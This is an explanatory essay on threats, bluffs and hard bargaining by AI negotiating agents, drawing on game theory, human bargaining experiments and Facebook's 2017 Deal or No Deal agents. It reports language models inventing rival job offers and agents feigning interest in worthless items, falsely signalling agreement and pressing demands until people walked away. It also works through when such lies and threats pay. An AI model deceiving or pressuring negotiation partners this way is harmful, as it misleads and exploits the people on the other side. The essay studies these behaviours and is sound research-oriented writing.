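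This prediction depends on when a party can leave, however. In the alternating-offer model, a party who wants to leave must first hear the other side's proposal, which gives the other side a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein contrast this with markets where people close binding deals quickly by telephone and a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its proposal. In those markets, there is one equilibrium in which the listener believes "this is my final offer" and another in which the listener doesn't. Software agents that can close a deal in seconds may be closer to the telephone markets than to the alternating-offer model.

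*Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Prouix and colleagues, 1995) studies a game that gives players no last chance to revise a claim before the other side exits. One player claims a share while the other simultaneously either makes a claim or opts out for a fixed payment, which leaves the first player with nothing. With 10 to divide and a payment of 6, the second player might opt out just as the first claims only 3, when 7 was available. An exit can therefore be a mistake and hurt the other side without being a threat.

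### Invented rival offers

An agent with no outside offer can claim to have one, and the two accounts differ on how much it gains by lying. Under deal-me-out, inventing an offer of 4 gains A nothing, and inventing one of 6 raises its share from 5 to 6. Under split-the-difference, the same lies raise its share to 7 and 8. So if an agent's training partners split the difference, rewarding the agent for its payoff favours inventing even a low offer.

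If A falsely claims an outside offer of 6, B may tell it to take that offer. If that ends the talks and leaves A with nothing, A gains on average from the lie only when B responds this way less than one time in six under deal-me-out, or less than 37.5 per cent of the time under split-the-difference. If A can still come back and settle for 5, it loses nothing by lying.

Language models can lie about having a better outside offer without being told to deceive. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) included a job negotiation in which a candidate has a written offer and may try to improve it by mentioning a better one. The scenario specifies what the candidate has, so a program can label a response deceptive if it claims a stronger offer. For each of four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, the researchers collected about 2,500 deceptive and 2,500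 honest negotiations. They chose those equal numbers, so the collection doesn't show how often the models lie.

The researchers cut each line of reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model continue 50 times from that point, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. In some cases, a single sentence raised the proportion of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. Across this task and four others, between 16 and 58 per cent of the deceptive examples contained such a jump, depending on the model. The first jump came, on average, a little past the middle of the reasoning. In those cases, the model's reasoning had already turned towards the lie before it wrote its answer.

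An invented offer doesn't meet the definition of a threat on any of the three baselines. It misleads B about how likely A is to leave, but if A does leave, B ends up where it would have been anyway. A has still wronged B, so deception needs its own test. The mechanical label works only where someone has recorded the true outside option, and a real employer rarely knows it. It also doesn't easily cover a candidate who says "other firms are interested", because the claim mentions no specific offer to check.

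### Where the baselines disagree

Under any sensible baseline, saying you will post fake reviews is a threat and saying you will go to the shop instead is not. Whether the cases in between are threats depends on which baseline you use.

| What the speaker announces | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with what others owe the target | Compared with the speaker never having come |
|---|---|---|---|
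| An honest bad review unless the seller refunds half the price | No threat, if buyers usually post one | No threat | Threat |
| A lawsuit unless the debtor repays a loan | No threat | No threat | Depends on whether one removes the loan as well |
| A strike unless wages rise | Threat | No threat, where workers have a right to strike | No threat |
| A sole supplier stopping deliveries unless the price doubles | Threat | Depends on the contract and on what counts as a fair price | No threat, unless Frankfurt's exception applies |

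Under subtraction, the buyer with a broken desk is making a threat, because the seller would have had no bad review if this buyer had never come. Many people would want an agent to be able to say "refund me or I'll tell other customers what happened", and the moral baseline permits it. But the moral baseline alone permits too much. It would also allow a buyer to say "sell it for 42, or I'll report your unpaid taxes", because reporting them is lawful and even public-spirited. Kiener describes how some theorists handle such blackmail by asking whether the announced act has a proper connection with the demand. Telling customers about a broken desk is connected to a demand for a refund, but the seller's taxes have nothing to do with the price of a desk.

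The same distinction applies to lawsuits. A creditor who says they will sue over an unpaid debt is only trying to collect what the debtor owes. If someone says they will sue over a claim they know is baseless, the lawsuit would do damage that the target has a right to be free of, and all three baselines count this as a threat. An agent that drafts legal letters would have to know which kind of claim it is making.

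Bargaining theory needs more than "deal" and "no deal" to describe a strike. Strikers withhold work while the relationship continues, without taking other jobs or destroying the factory. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein argue that the disagreement point in such talks should be what each side receives during the strike. Suppose the workers and the firm are dividing 10 a day. During a strike, a union fund pays the workers 1 a day, and idle machines cost the firm 3. The Nash bargaining solution gives the workers the share w that maximizes (w − 1) × (13 − w), which is 7. A job elsewhere that paid them 4 would make no difference, because it pays less than 7. The strike puts the firm at −3, below the 0 it would have with no factory to pay for, but that loss comes from the firm's own commitments, since the workers have only stopped working.

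When a sole supplier doubles its price, whether that is a threat depends as much on how the customer became dependent as on what the supplier says. If the customer has always been free to hold stock or find a second source, the increase is hard bargaining. If the supplier bought up its rivals to create the dependence, it is closer to Zimmerman's employer. A reader could not tell the two cases apart from the transcript of the negotiation.

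Lamond avoids baselines by looking at the speaker's reason. In his view, a speaker makes a coercive threat when he proposes an act because the target doesn't want it. The first buyer would go to the shop even if the seller didn't care, because she needs a desk. The buyer who threatens to post fake reviews would have no reason to post them if the seller didn't mind. This test separates the first two buyers, but it also counts strikers as making coercive threats, because they stop work because it hurts the firm. It also misses a threat to ruin the seller if it comes from a competitor who would profit from the damage however the seller felt about it.

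### Labelling threats in transcripts

Researchers who count threats have to turn these distinctions into instructions. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, had two agents divide road space, one representing self-driving cars and the other human drivers. Both ran on Gemma3-12B, a fairly small language model. In each of up to five rounds, an agent wrote a private target and note, then a public claim and message. The agents reached a deal if their public claims added up to no more than the whole road. If they had no deal after five rounds, each group got a share in proportion to its traffic. The researchers ran 1,080 negotiations, varying the traffic, whether the agents had aggressive or fair-minded goals, and whether they received background knowledge about traffic.

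Gemma3-12B also labelled every message with one of six attitudes: acknowledge, evidence, ignore, dismiss, push or threat. A message is a threat if the speaker says or clearly signals that it will worsen the other side's bargaining situation unless the other side changes its position. An angry tone or a warning that the talks may fail doesn't count. Mentioning the fallback counts only when the speaker explicitly uses it as leverage. For private notes, the labeller looks for a condition, a response by the speaker and a resulting disadvantage for the opponent. It must also check who is threatening whom, so that an agent's complaint about a threat isn't counted as one.

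Suppose self-driving cars make up 60 per cent of the road's normal capacity and human drivers 20 per cent. If they reach no deal, the fallback gives the cars 75 per cent of the road and the humans 25. Under the rule, "Without a deal, we would get 75 per cent" is not a threat, but "Take 30 per cent, or we'll hold out until you get 25" is one, because the agent uses the fallback as leverage. But holding out would leave the human drivers with the same share that the rules assign when there is no deal, so the agent sending the second message is using its outside option.

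The leverage rule therefore overcounts threats. People mention an outside option to get a better price, so nearly every effective use of one is leverage. In practice, the label depends on how bluntly the agent negotiates. An agent that reminds its opponent of the 25 per cent and then asks for a concession applies the same pressure, but might be labelled "push" or "evidence". The study's own example of a threat, "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further", is also hard bargaining, not a threat, by the subtraction test, because a higher claim takes nothing from the other side unless it agrees.

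The design also limits what the label can detect. Neither agent has an action that would push the other below the fallback, although each round of delay makes every outcome worth 10 per cent less. Unless an agent invents some harm in its messages, such as cars blocking a lane, anything the labeller marks as a threat will be hard bargaining under the stricter definition. Zhou and colleagues warn that labels from a language model may be unreliable, particularly for rare categories, and threats were rare.

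A more informative scheme would record separately whether the speaker relies on what would happen anyway without a deal and whether it announces harm beyond that. When the scenario fixes the payoffs, a program can check for the additional harm, much as Merrill and Srivastava check a claimed job offer against the real one. A person would still need to judge cases involving honest reviews or legitimate debts.

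## When do threats pay between people?

In the split of 10, A profits from threatening only if B refuses less than about 29 per cent of the time, and bargaining theory doesn't predict how often people refuse. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on threats since the late 1950s. The results are relevant to AI agents because language models learned to negotiate from human writing and will sometimes negotiate with people.

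Negotiation researchers commonly use "threat" for any demand that comes with a warning about the consequences of refusing. This includes announcing that you will walk away, which the stricter definition treats as hard bargaining. Experiments that gave players the power to do damage had different results from those that gave them only the power to say no.

### The trucking game

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published the best-known experiment on this question in 1960. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016), pairs of women each ran an imaginary trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and started with 4 dollars. A delivery paid 60 cents, minus one cent for every second the trip took. The short route included a one-lane stretch, and when two trucks met there, one eventually had to back up. A player could avoid the other truck by taking a long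 road, but lost 10 cents on each trip that way.

These prices made it worth sharing the short route. A player who lost 10 cents on the long route had spent 70 seconds on the trip. The long route was 50% longer than the short one, according to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), so a clear run on the short route would take about 47 seconds and earn about 13 cents. Waiting for the other truck therefore earned more than taking the long route if the wait was under about 23 seconds. Each pair played 20 rounds, which gave them time to work out how to take turns.

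Deutsch and Krauss varied who could block the road. In one condition neither player had a gate, in another only Acme had one, and in the third each player had a gate at her own end of the one-lane stretch. Acme could shut her gate, force Bolt to reverse, then open it and drive through. The players couldn't talk. The experimenter told them to earn as much as they could for themselves and not to care about the other's profit. This instruction is a rough human counterpart of rewarding an AI agent for its own payoff.

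When neither player had a gate, they soon learned to share the road, and each made a profit on average. When only Acme had a gate, both players lost money, though Acme lost less than Bolt. When both had gates, they got into standoffs straight away and lost the most.

The gate put Acme ahead of Bolt, but Acme still did worse than players in the condition without gates. Such a gate would therefore help an agent scored on how far it beats its partner, but hurt one scored only on its own earnings. Oddly, once Acme had a gate, Bolt lost less without a gate of her own than with one.

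This is partly because each player loses a cent a second while the two trucks block each other, and in Nash's formula a threat gains the speaker nothing if it costs them as much as it costs the target. When only Acme had a gate, the costs favoured Acme, but Bolt could still leave her truck in the one-lane stretch, and then Acme couldn't get through either.

Deutsch and Krauss also pointed to pride. PsyBlog gives the example of a neighbour who asks you to water the plants during a holiday. Agreeing makes you look kind. But if the neighbour threatens to leave the television blaring the whole time unless you agree, giving in looks weak, and most people resist. *The Face of Bargaining*, a paper on these experiments, likewise discusses the results in terms of players' need to keep "face".

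Letting the players talk through headphones in a second experiment didn't change their earnings significantly, and they said it was difficult to start a conversation with a stranger. In a third experiment, players had to say something on every trip. This brought the earnings of pairs with one gate close to those of pairs with none, but it did little for pairs with two gates. An AI agent that negotiates by text is always in the same situation as players in the third experiment, because it can't make a move without sending a message.

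### Were the gates to blame?

Other researchers soon challenged the result, and Mack's (1969) doctoral thesis in psychology, *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game*, reviewed the dispute. Borah repeated the experiment in 1963 and concluded that the original pattern was probably spurious, caused by the length of the longer road and by differences that made the conditions hard to compare. In a second experiment, Borah introduced an electric shock. It did not significantly change what the bargainers earned, whether the instructions described it as a way to make the other side yield, described it as a warning of unpleasantness to come, or gave no explanation.

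Froman and Cohen then used a different bargaining game to try to avoid the faults that critics had found in the original. Their data still strongly supported the claim that people bargain less efficiently when threats are available, although the size of the losses in the original game was probably due in part to the layout of its roads.

These results concern having the power to threaten, and it is harder to establish whether players gain by using it. In 1964, Meeker, Shure and Moore studied bargaining on a computer and found that pairs in which both players used threats earned significantly less together than pairs in which at least one held back. But the difference was mainly associated with how cooperative the players had been before the game. People who like to cooperate probably threaten less and also share better, so the threats themselves may not have caused all of the loss. The same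 researchers suggested that a player who meets every threat quickly and consistently with a counter-threat may contain a belligerent partner, and that hesitating or wavering makes escalation more likely, so Bolt's result should not be read as advice to put up with everything.

The game has other limits. PsyBlog points out that it put players under time pressure and had one fairly obvious solution. The players were clerical and supervisory workers with no training in negotiation. Mack describes the money as imaginary, so players lost no real money by being stubborn. Some players also learned to manage the gates and did better as the game went on. The all-female sample is less of a worry, because Mack had 96 pairs of students play a version of the game for 30 rounds and found no difference between pairs of men and pairs of women. Their results were instead related to personality, including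 emotional stability and cooperativeness.

A more basic objection is that Deutsch and Krauss were measuring what happens when bargainers can hurt each other, not the effect of explicit threats. Players in the first experiment could close a gate, but they couldn't announce anything, so they couldn't say they would close it unless the other side gave way. A player might read a closed gate as a demand, as revenge or as an attempt to get through first.

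### Threats made only of words

Most AI negotiators can only send messages. Economists call messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody "cheap talk", and most bargaining models assume that such threats have little or no effect.

The ultimatum game is a simple test of whether threats pay. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept anything above zero, so their threat to "turn down anything under 4" is empty. But *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2003) found that offers and responses were influenced by threats of future actions that the other side had no good reason to believe, as well as by lies about private information. These effects appeared in both the short term and the long term.

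A higher offer raises the responder's payoff only if the responder accepts it. In another experiment published in 2003, Rankin let responders send a request before the proposer made an offer. Proposers offered more when responders asked for more, but responders who could make requests also rejected offers more often. If a request raises the offer from 4 to 4.5, one additional rejection in every nine games cancels the gain, bringing the responder's average back to 4.

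In an ultimatum game, the worst either player can do to the other is leave them with nothing, which is also what they get without a deal. A responder who threatens to reject an offer is therefore more like a buyer who threatens to buy from a shop instead than one who threatens to post fake reviews. These experiments are good evidence that empty talk can influence people, but weak evidence about threats of harm.

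Making a threat can also make a person readier to carry it out. Tingley and Walter ran experiments on an entry-deterrence game, in which a defender tries to keep rivals out and either fights or gives way if one enters. Players earned real rewards based on their results. Threats that cost defenders nothing to make deterred rivals in the early periods of play, and defenders became readier to fight after making them. This may be because people who issue a warning expect others to heed it and are more frustrated when they don't, which makes punishing them more attractive. A bluff may then end in a real fight, and a calculation that treats threats as empty would leave out the resulting harm to the person who made it. Whether language models pick up this habit from human text is an open question.

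### Calm threats and angry ones

*Hot or cold* (Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2011) compared threats with anger in three experiments, in which people negotiated by computer with a simulated counterpart that sent prepared messages. In the first, anger drew concessions because recipients took it as a sign of a threat. In the second, an open threat drew more concessions than anger, partly because people saw the threatening counterpart as confident and in control. In the third, threats again did better than anger, this time with recipients who had an attractive alternative to the deal.

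The third result is the most surprising, because people with a good outside option should be harder to pressure. But it compares a threat with anger, so it doesn't show that threats worked as well on people with a good outside option as on people without one.

Krakovsky (2012) recommends overt, well-timed threats for tough negotiations and includes a summary of the findings from Margaret Neale of Stanford, one of the researchers. *Not All Threats are Created Equal* (Sinaceur and Neale, 2005) also examined how open a threat is and when it comes. A person may struggle to sound calm while making a threat, but a language model has no temper to control and can write a calm threat as easily as an angry one.

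The simulated counterpart limits what these experiments can show. Participants could refuse it, but they couldn't punish it or refuse to work with it next month. Adam and Brett's 2015 review of studies of anger in negotiation found that 85 per cent relied on confederates, either people playing a part or computer programs. Such studies can measure what the target gives up, but not how the tactic harms the person using it. Training an agent against a fixed partner has the same limitation.

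Tone alone can also affect the price. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* compared negotiators who wrote in a "warm and friendly" style with others who were "tough and firm", while holding the first offer constant. Measured with a trained language-processing program, the two styles differed mainly in message length and politeness. The tough negotiators got better economic results. If this carries over to AI agents, rewarding a model for its payoff would push it towards shorter, blunter messages even in negotiations without threats, because politeness would lower its payoff.

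### Hard bargaining in 34 studies

The broadest evidence concerns hard bargaining tactics in general. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of distributive negotiations, in which the parties divide a fixed amount. Hard strategies brought better economic outcomes, while soft strategies left the parties feeling better about each other and the negotiation.

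The analysis drew on 135 measurements of economic outcomes and only 30 of socioemotional outcomes, so its economic result is better supported than its relational one. Like a payoff reward, the literature emphasizes money over the relationship. Because the negotiations were distributive, the analysis also can't show what hard bargaining does when a better deal is available, such as adding delivery to the sale of the desk.

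More than 7,000 people took part in these experiments, according to the trade-press report *Negotiation strategies*. It quotes Joachim Hüffmeier as saying that hardness works especially well when the parties can see each other, and less well by telephone or over the internet. He suggested that signalling dominance is probably easier across a table. An AI agent that haggles by text can't be seen, so the average gain in the meta-analysis probably overstates what it could expect from hard bargaining with people. Some gain is still possible by text, since the computer-mediated experiments on threats also found concessions.

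A bigger gap in the research is how often negotiations fail. Most studies measure the quality of deals, and far fewer measure whether the parties reach one. Studies of whether hard bargaining causes impasses have given mixed results, often with small samples and very simple tasks. Suppose a soft buyer pays 50 for the desk and gains 10, while a hard buyer pays 45 and gains 15. The hard buyer does better in completed sales, but if more than a third of the hard buyer's negotiations fail, a soft buyer who always closes earns more on average. A payoff reward that gives zero for an impasse counts this loss, so in this respect training is a stricter test of hard bargaining than many of the experiments on people.

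### What happens after the deal

Other losses can come later, when lost trust affects future dealings. *The effects of emotional expressions in negotiation* (2020), a meta-analysis of 64 published and unpublished studies, found that negotiators who express negative emotions generally win larger concessions but lose trust. In a meta-analysis of 38 studies, Kong, Dirks and Ferrin found considerable support for a model in which trust shapes both how people negotiate and what they get, although the size and direction of the effect depended on circumstances.

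Suppose A and B will divide 10 twice. If A doesn't threaten, it gets 5 each time, or 10 in total. If A threatens in the first negotiation, it gets 7.5, but B may then refuse to deal with A again. Even if B would split the second 10 evenly, A gains by threatening only if B is more than 50% likely to return. A score that counts only the first deal would show A getting 7.5 instead of 5 and leave out the possible loss of the second deal. It would also miss a seller who agreed to a low price for a desk under pressure and then delivered it late or scratched.

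People can retaliate inside a series of negotiations too. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) studied this by having anonymous pairs exchange messages and offers in four ultimatum games with fairly large sums at stake. A responder who punishes a proposer by rejecting an offer gives up money, which someone who cares only about the current payoff would never do. A training partner that maximises its own score in each negotiation will therefore under-represent this kind of revenge.

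Expecting to meet again doesn't always restrain people. Mack describes an experiment by Marlowe, Gergen and Doob in which players faced a partner who mostly cooperated. Players who knew nothing personal about the partner exploited him more when they didn't expect to meet him afterwards. But players who had learned that he was egotistical exploited him more when they did expect to meet him. A future meeting may give people a reason to be kind, or to show early on that they won't be pushed around.

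Threats don't always damage relations either. Some research has found that people think better of a counterpart who combines promises with threats than of one who only makes promises, perhaps because the latter is easy to exploit. Jeanne Brett of Northwestern University and her colleagues have argued that a threat can be necessary in a few situations, such as a heated deadlock. They present threats as a way to restart talks, which is a narrower use than getting more from a partner who is already willing to deal.

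### Where pressure paid, and what training copies

People gained from threats or hard bargaining under fairly specific conditions. Several of those conditions also hold in a one-shot training task, where each negotiation starts afresh and earns its own score.

| Condition that helped | Evidence from people | Does one-shot training have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The target can't answer in kind | Two gates did more damage than one, and a simulated counterpart was beyond anyone's revenge | Yes against a fixed partner, no in self-play if both copies can do the same harm |
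| Nobody expects to meet again | Players exploited an unknown, cooperative partner more | Yes |
| The target has no record to check | Costless threats deterred rivals in early periods | Yes, unless the partner is also learning |
| The speaker seems calm | Threats drew more concessions than anger, partly through poise | Yes, for any fluent model |
| The parties can see each other | Hard bargaining worked best face to face | No |

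The third row may matter most. In Tingley and Walter's game, costless threats deterred rivals early on, before they had much experience of the defender. When training starts each negotiation afresh, the other side never gains that experience, so an agent could keep using a bluff that a human counterpart might soon stop believing.

There is much less evidence that threats of real damage pay, and those are the threats that worry people most. In the experiments where players could do such damage, the ability didn't raise their earnings. Acme earned less with a gate than players earned without one, and the ability to give electric shocks in Borah's experiment left earnings about the same. Threats won concessions mainly in experiments where they were only verbal. In those, the speaker usually had little to lose, and the worst announced outcome was often just no deal. A one-shot task in which an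 agent can threaten any harm and never has to carry it out is much more like the verbal experiments than the ones with real damage.

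## What did the 2017 "Deal or No Deal" agents learn?

Several of the conditions that helped people profit from pressure also held in a 2017 experiment at Facebook's AI laboratory. The researchers rewarded a program for the points it won in one-off negotiations in English. Its practice partner never changed and so could not learn to retaliate. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deal or No Deal?* that the resulting agents bargained harder than agents that only imitated people, and that they had learned to deceive. Writers on AI safety have cited the experiment for the finding about deception.

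### Books, hats and balls

Two players see the same small collection of items, such as two books, a hat and three balls, and divide it by typing messages to each other. Each player has private point values for the items. In Lewis and colleagues' printed examples, the whole collection is worth 10 points to each player. According to Facebook's announcement, *Deal or no deal*, the researchers chose the values so that the players could never both get their best result. When the conversation ends, each player separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries don't match, if either player walks away, or if they have no deal after ten rounds.

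Neither player has an outside option, so the disagreement point is always (0, 0). But the players often care about different items, so a good trade can enlarge the surplus, as delivery did in the desk example.

The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. He, Chen and colleagues later found, in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), that these conversations averaged 6.6 messages of about 8 words each. Most messages were direct offers, such as "I want the ball."

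### Imitation, reward and planning

The agents predate today's large language models. The researchers first trained a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes text one word at a time, to predict what a person would say next in one of the conversations. The New Scientist article *Chatbots learn how to negotiate and drive a hard bargain* (Reynolds, 2017) described this imitation model as a weak negotiator that agreed too readily to bad terms.

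The second step was reinforcement learning on the agent's own points, over thousands of practice negotiations against a frozen copy of the imitation model.

The third step, called dialogue rollouts, does not change the network's weights. Before sending a message, the agent drafts several candidates. For each one, the network repeatedly simulates the rest of the conversation, writing both the agent's messages and a simulated human's replies. The agent sends the candidate with the highest average score.

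Reynolds described the aim of the game as scoring more points than the opponent, but the researchers' reward counted only the agent's own points.

### The "secret language"

The researchers froze the partner because, when they updated both agents, the two drifted away from English. They also kept training the agent on human conversations while rewarding it for points. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives an example of the drift, in which a bot would write "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would have three items and leave the rest. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, as saying at the time that there had been "no reward to sticking to English language".

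The press turned this into a story about dangerous machines. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI* lists headlines from 30 July to 1 August 2017, including one in the Independent about robots "shut down" for talking in their own language. But according to Kahn, the researchers changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, not out of fear, and the research continued. Reynolds had already described the drift publicly on 14 June.

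The drift does illustrate the concern about payoff rewards, because rewarding only points does nothing to keep the English readable. Reynolds reports that the bot trained only to maximise its score negotiated slightly better than the one that also kept close to human language. Unreadable messages would also hide any threats, since people couldn't detect them from the scores alone.

### Harder bargaining and failed talks

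Lewis and colleagues found that the reward and the rollouts each significantly raised the agent's score against the imitation model, and that an agent with both did best. The best agents also reached agreement with the imitation model more often than pairs of people did with each other. In a later version of the system, described in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), the agent averaged 5.08 points against a copy of itself, and 7.81 when it used rollouts and the copy did not.

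In negotiations with people, the agent with both the reward and the rollouts scored higher than its human partners, and its conversations averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. But the goal-driven agents failed to reach a deal significantly more often. The researchers blamed this largely on the agents' aggressive tactics, which included rephrasing the same demand at every turn. Many people chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent who wouldn't compromise. The researchers acknowledged that their simulated partner didn't capture this behavior well, so the agent had little chance to learn that stubbornness could lose it the deal.

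Facebook gave a more favorable account in its announcement. It wrote that people sometimes walk away with no deal, whereas the model keeps negotiating until it succeeds, but it didn't mention that people were walking away from the model.

He and colleagues measured how much this stubbornness could hurt an agent's results. They retrained word-by-word agents using the original code, but left out the rollouts and the extra training on human conversations, so their agents were cruder than Facebook's best. They also built agents that separate strategy from wording. A simple program translates each incoming message into a move such as "propose" or "insist", a network chooses the next move, and a search through human messages finds a sentence to express it. Training on the reward changes only the choice of moves. Mechanical Turk workers then negotiated with each version. The averages below appear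 to count failed talks as zero.

| Who negotiated with the human partner | Average points: negotiator, partner | Talks that ended in a deal | Average length in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 5.5, 5.3 | 78% | 5.8 |
| Word-by-word agent, imitation only | 4.7, 5.0 | 70% | 5.0 |
| Word-by-word agent, payoff reward | 2.9, 1.8 | 33% | 10.4 |
| Separate-strategy agent, imitation only | 5.2, 5.0 | 67% | 7.0 |
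| Separate-strategy agent, payoff reward | 3.3, 2.3 | 38% | 9.5 |
| Separate-strategy agent, hand-written rules | 5.2, 5.2 | 72% | 8.0 |

The payoff reward improved the deals that people accepted but lowered the agent's overall score. The word-by-word agent earned about 8.8 points per deal (2.9/0.33), up from 6.7 for the imitation agent (4.7/0.70). But it closed only 33 per cent of its talks, and it needed to close about 53 per cent to match the imitation agent overall. Its human partners' average score fell from 5.0 to 1.8.

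The training reward included a one-point penalty for failing to agree, but this did little good because the simulated partner often gave in after a few rounds of insistence, while real people became annoyed. Separating strategy from wording made the agent sound more human, but it still insisted on its offer. The hand-written rules did better by making concessions. They estimated what the partner valued and gave up the item with the lowest value to the agent relative to its value to the partner.

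He et al. also tried other rewards. Agents rewarded for long conversations tended to delay submitting a final offer, and agents rewarded for equal outcomes closed deals about as often as pairs of people did.

Yarats and Lewis separated strategy from wording differently. Their network first picks one of 50 codes, each representing the effect a message should have on the conversation, and then writes a sentence to match. When the reward changed only the choice of code, the agent repeated a message in 1 per cent of conversations, compared with 12 per cent for an agent trained the earlier way. In tests with people, the new agent averaged 5.42 points after imitation alone, 6.26 with the reward and 7.45 with rollouts instead of the reward, while people averaged 6.64. These results look much better than those of He and colleagues, but Yarats and Lewis report no agreement rates, and their averages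 may leave out failed talks.

### Feigned interest

Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which an agent first showed interest in an item worth nothing to it, then gave it up as if making a concession. They wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The 2023 survey *AI Deception* repeats the finding and calls the behaviour a "deceptive plan".

In the example printed in the paper, the players divide four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat is worth 5 points to the agent, and the rest is worth nothing. To the human, each book is worth 1 point, and the hats and ball are worth 2 each. The agent offers the ball in exchange for everything else. The human refuses, saying the ball "is not going to give me anything". The agent then asks for only the hats, and the human accepts. The agent scores 10 and the human 6.

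Giving up the books looked generous, but the agent would have scored 10 under either proposal. The example doesn't show that the agent gained anything from the trick, however. The final deal has the highest Nash product available, 10 × 6 = 60, compared with 5 × 8 = 40 if each player took one hat. The human might well have agreed if the agent had asked for just the hats at the start. The human's reply was also untrue, because the ball was worth 2 points to them.

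It's also debatable whether the agent lied. It asked for the books but never claimed to value them. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker doesn't believe, so asking for too much isn't a lie by that definition. It still misleads, because players have to guess each other's values from their requests. The same essay argues that lying about one's limits can be acceptable in haggling when, by custom, nobody has reason to trust such claims, but it warns that people may trust a chatbot on any subject. According to Facebook, most people in the tests didn't realise they were talking to a bot, so they probably interpreted its requests as they would another person's.

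The larger problem is that the researchers gave examples of the trick without reporting how often the agent trained on points, the imitation model or the human players used it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the reward taught the trick or the agent copied it from people. In its post, Facebook called it a tactic "that people use regularly" and then said the bot had discovered it. A Quartz article excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Built an AI System That Learned To Lie* reported that Facebook wasn't sure which explanation was right. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* treats the finding as an example of agents learning deception from human negotiators.

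Most likely, the agents learned their moves from people, and the reward made some of those moves more common. When the imitation model negotiated with itself, 76 per cent of its messages appeared word for word in the human conversations. Rollouts can only choose among messages that the network already tends to write, and a person might open with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else" whatever the items were worth. But if a simulated partner is more willing to settle after a concession, both the reward and the rollouts will make the agent more likely to ask for worthless items first. Researchers could test this by counting how often people, the imitation model and the reward-trained agent ask for a worthless item and later drop it, because each scenario records both players' values.

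There is better evidence about the origin of another misleading habit. Some agents began a message with "Deal" and then proposed something different. In an example from Yarats and Lewis, a player offers two hats and gets the reply "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". They saw this only in agents that used rollouts, so the planning step probably produced it. Lewis and colleagues attributed it to the training data, in which people usually wrote "I agree" near the end of a conversation and their partners rarely haggled any further. In simulations, a message that began this way therefore seemed likely to close the deal, but real people found it frustrating.

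Researchers have since used the game to study deception by large language models. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), which also covers training models to deceive less, uses it as one of four test settings to examine how agents mislead each other about what items are worth. Lewis and colleagues reported this behaviour but did not count how often it occurred.

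### What could an agent threaten?

The game gives players almost nothing to threaten each other with. A player can refuse a deal, or enter a division that doesn't match the one they agreed on, and in both cases both players score zero. The partner would also have scored zero if the agent had never taken part, so a refusal does no harm by the subtraction baseline. Neither player can push the other below the disagreement point, so neither has the extra leverage that players have in Nash's game with threats.

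The agents did issue ultimatums. In one conversation that Yarats and Lewis printed, an agent writes "I need the hat or no deal" and the other replies "Then no deal." Both may have been bluffing, since they kept talking and reached a deal worth 10 points to the first agent and 9 to the second. Yarats and Lewis also call repeating a demand until the other side accepts it an "extortion tactic". Under the stricter definition this is hard bargaining, because the partner risks nothing worse than having no deal.

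An agent could still have threatened an invented harm, since it could type anything. But it had learned to negotiate from conversations made up mostly of direct offers, so it would rarely have tried this, and a partner trained on the same conversations would have had little reason to give in. Lewis and colleagues reported feigned interest and stubbornness but no threats of harm. This kind of experiment would probably have produced none even if payoff rewards do encourage threats. To test whether rewards encourage threats, researchers could add a move that takes 1 point from the agent and 6 from its partner, as in the split of 10, and compare how often the imitation model and the reward-trained agent announce it.

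## What did CICERO's honesty constraints do?

Facebook's 2017 agents could hurt a partner only by refusing a deal. The board game Diplomacy gives players much more to threaten each other with. Seven players each run a European power and fight over 34 regions called supply centres. Each turn, they talk privately in pairs about anything they like, then all submit their orders at the same time. An attack on a defended region usually fails without another player's support, so players need allies. Promises aren't binding, so a player can agree to a truce and attack in the same turn.

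Threats fit easily into these talks. The player running France might write to England, "Take your fleet out of the Channel, or I'll help Germany take Belgium from you." By the subtraction baseline this is a threat, because England would have kept Belgium if France had stayed out. By the other baselines it may not be, since attacks are normal in a war game and no player is obliged to let England keep a region. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) adapted a scheme for annotating Diplomacy messages and added "threaten" and "warn" to its vocabulary.

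In 2022, Meta presented CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy with people in English. Its developers rewarded it for winning but tried to keep it honest.

### Winning shaped the moves

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO, in which a planning program chooses the moves and a language model writes messages to fit them. The developers trained both on records from a Diplomacy website, including 40,408 games with conversations and about 12.9 million messages.

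The planner uses an estimate of each player's final score, learned through self-play. A player who captures 18 supply centres takes the whole score. Otherwise, in the league where CICERO competed, each player's share is proportional to the square of their number of centres. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so two neighbours can both gain only if another player loses.

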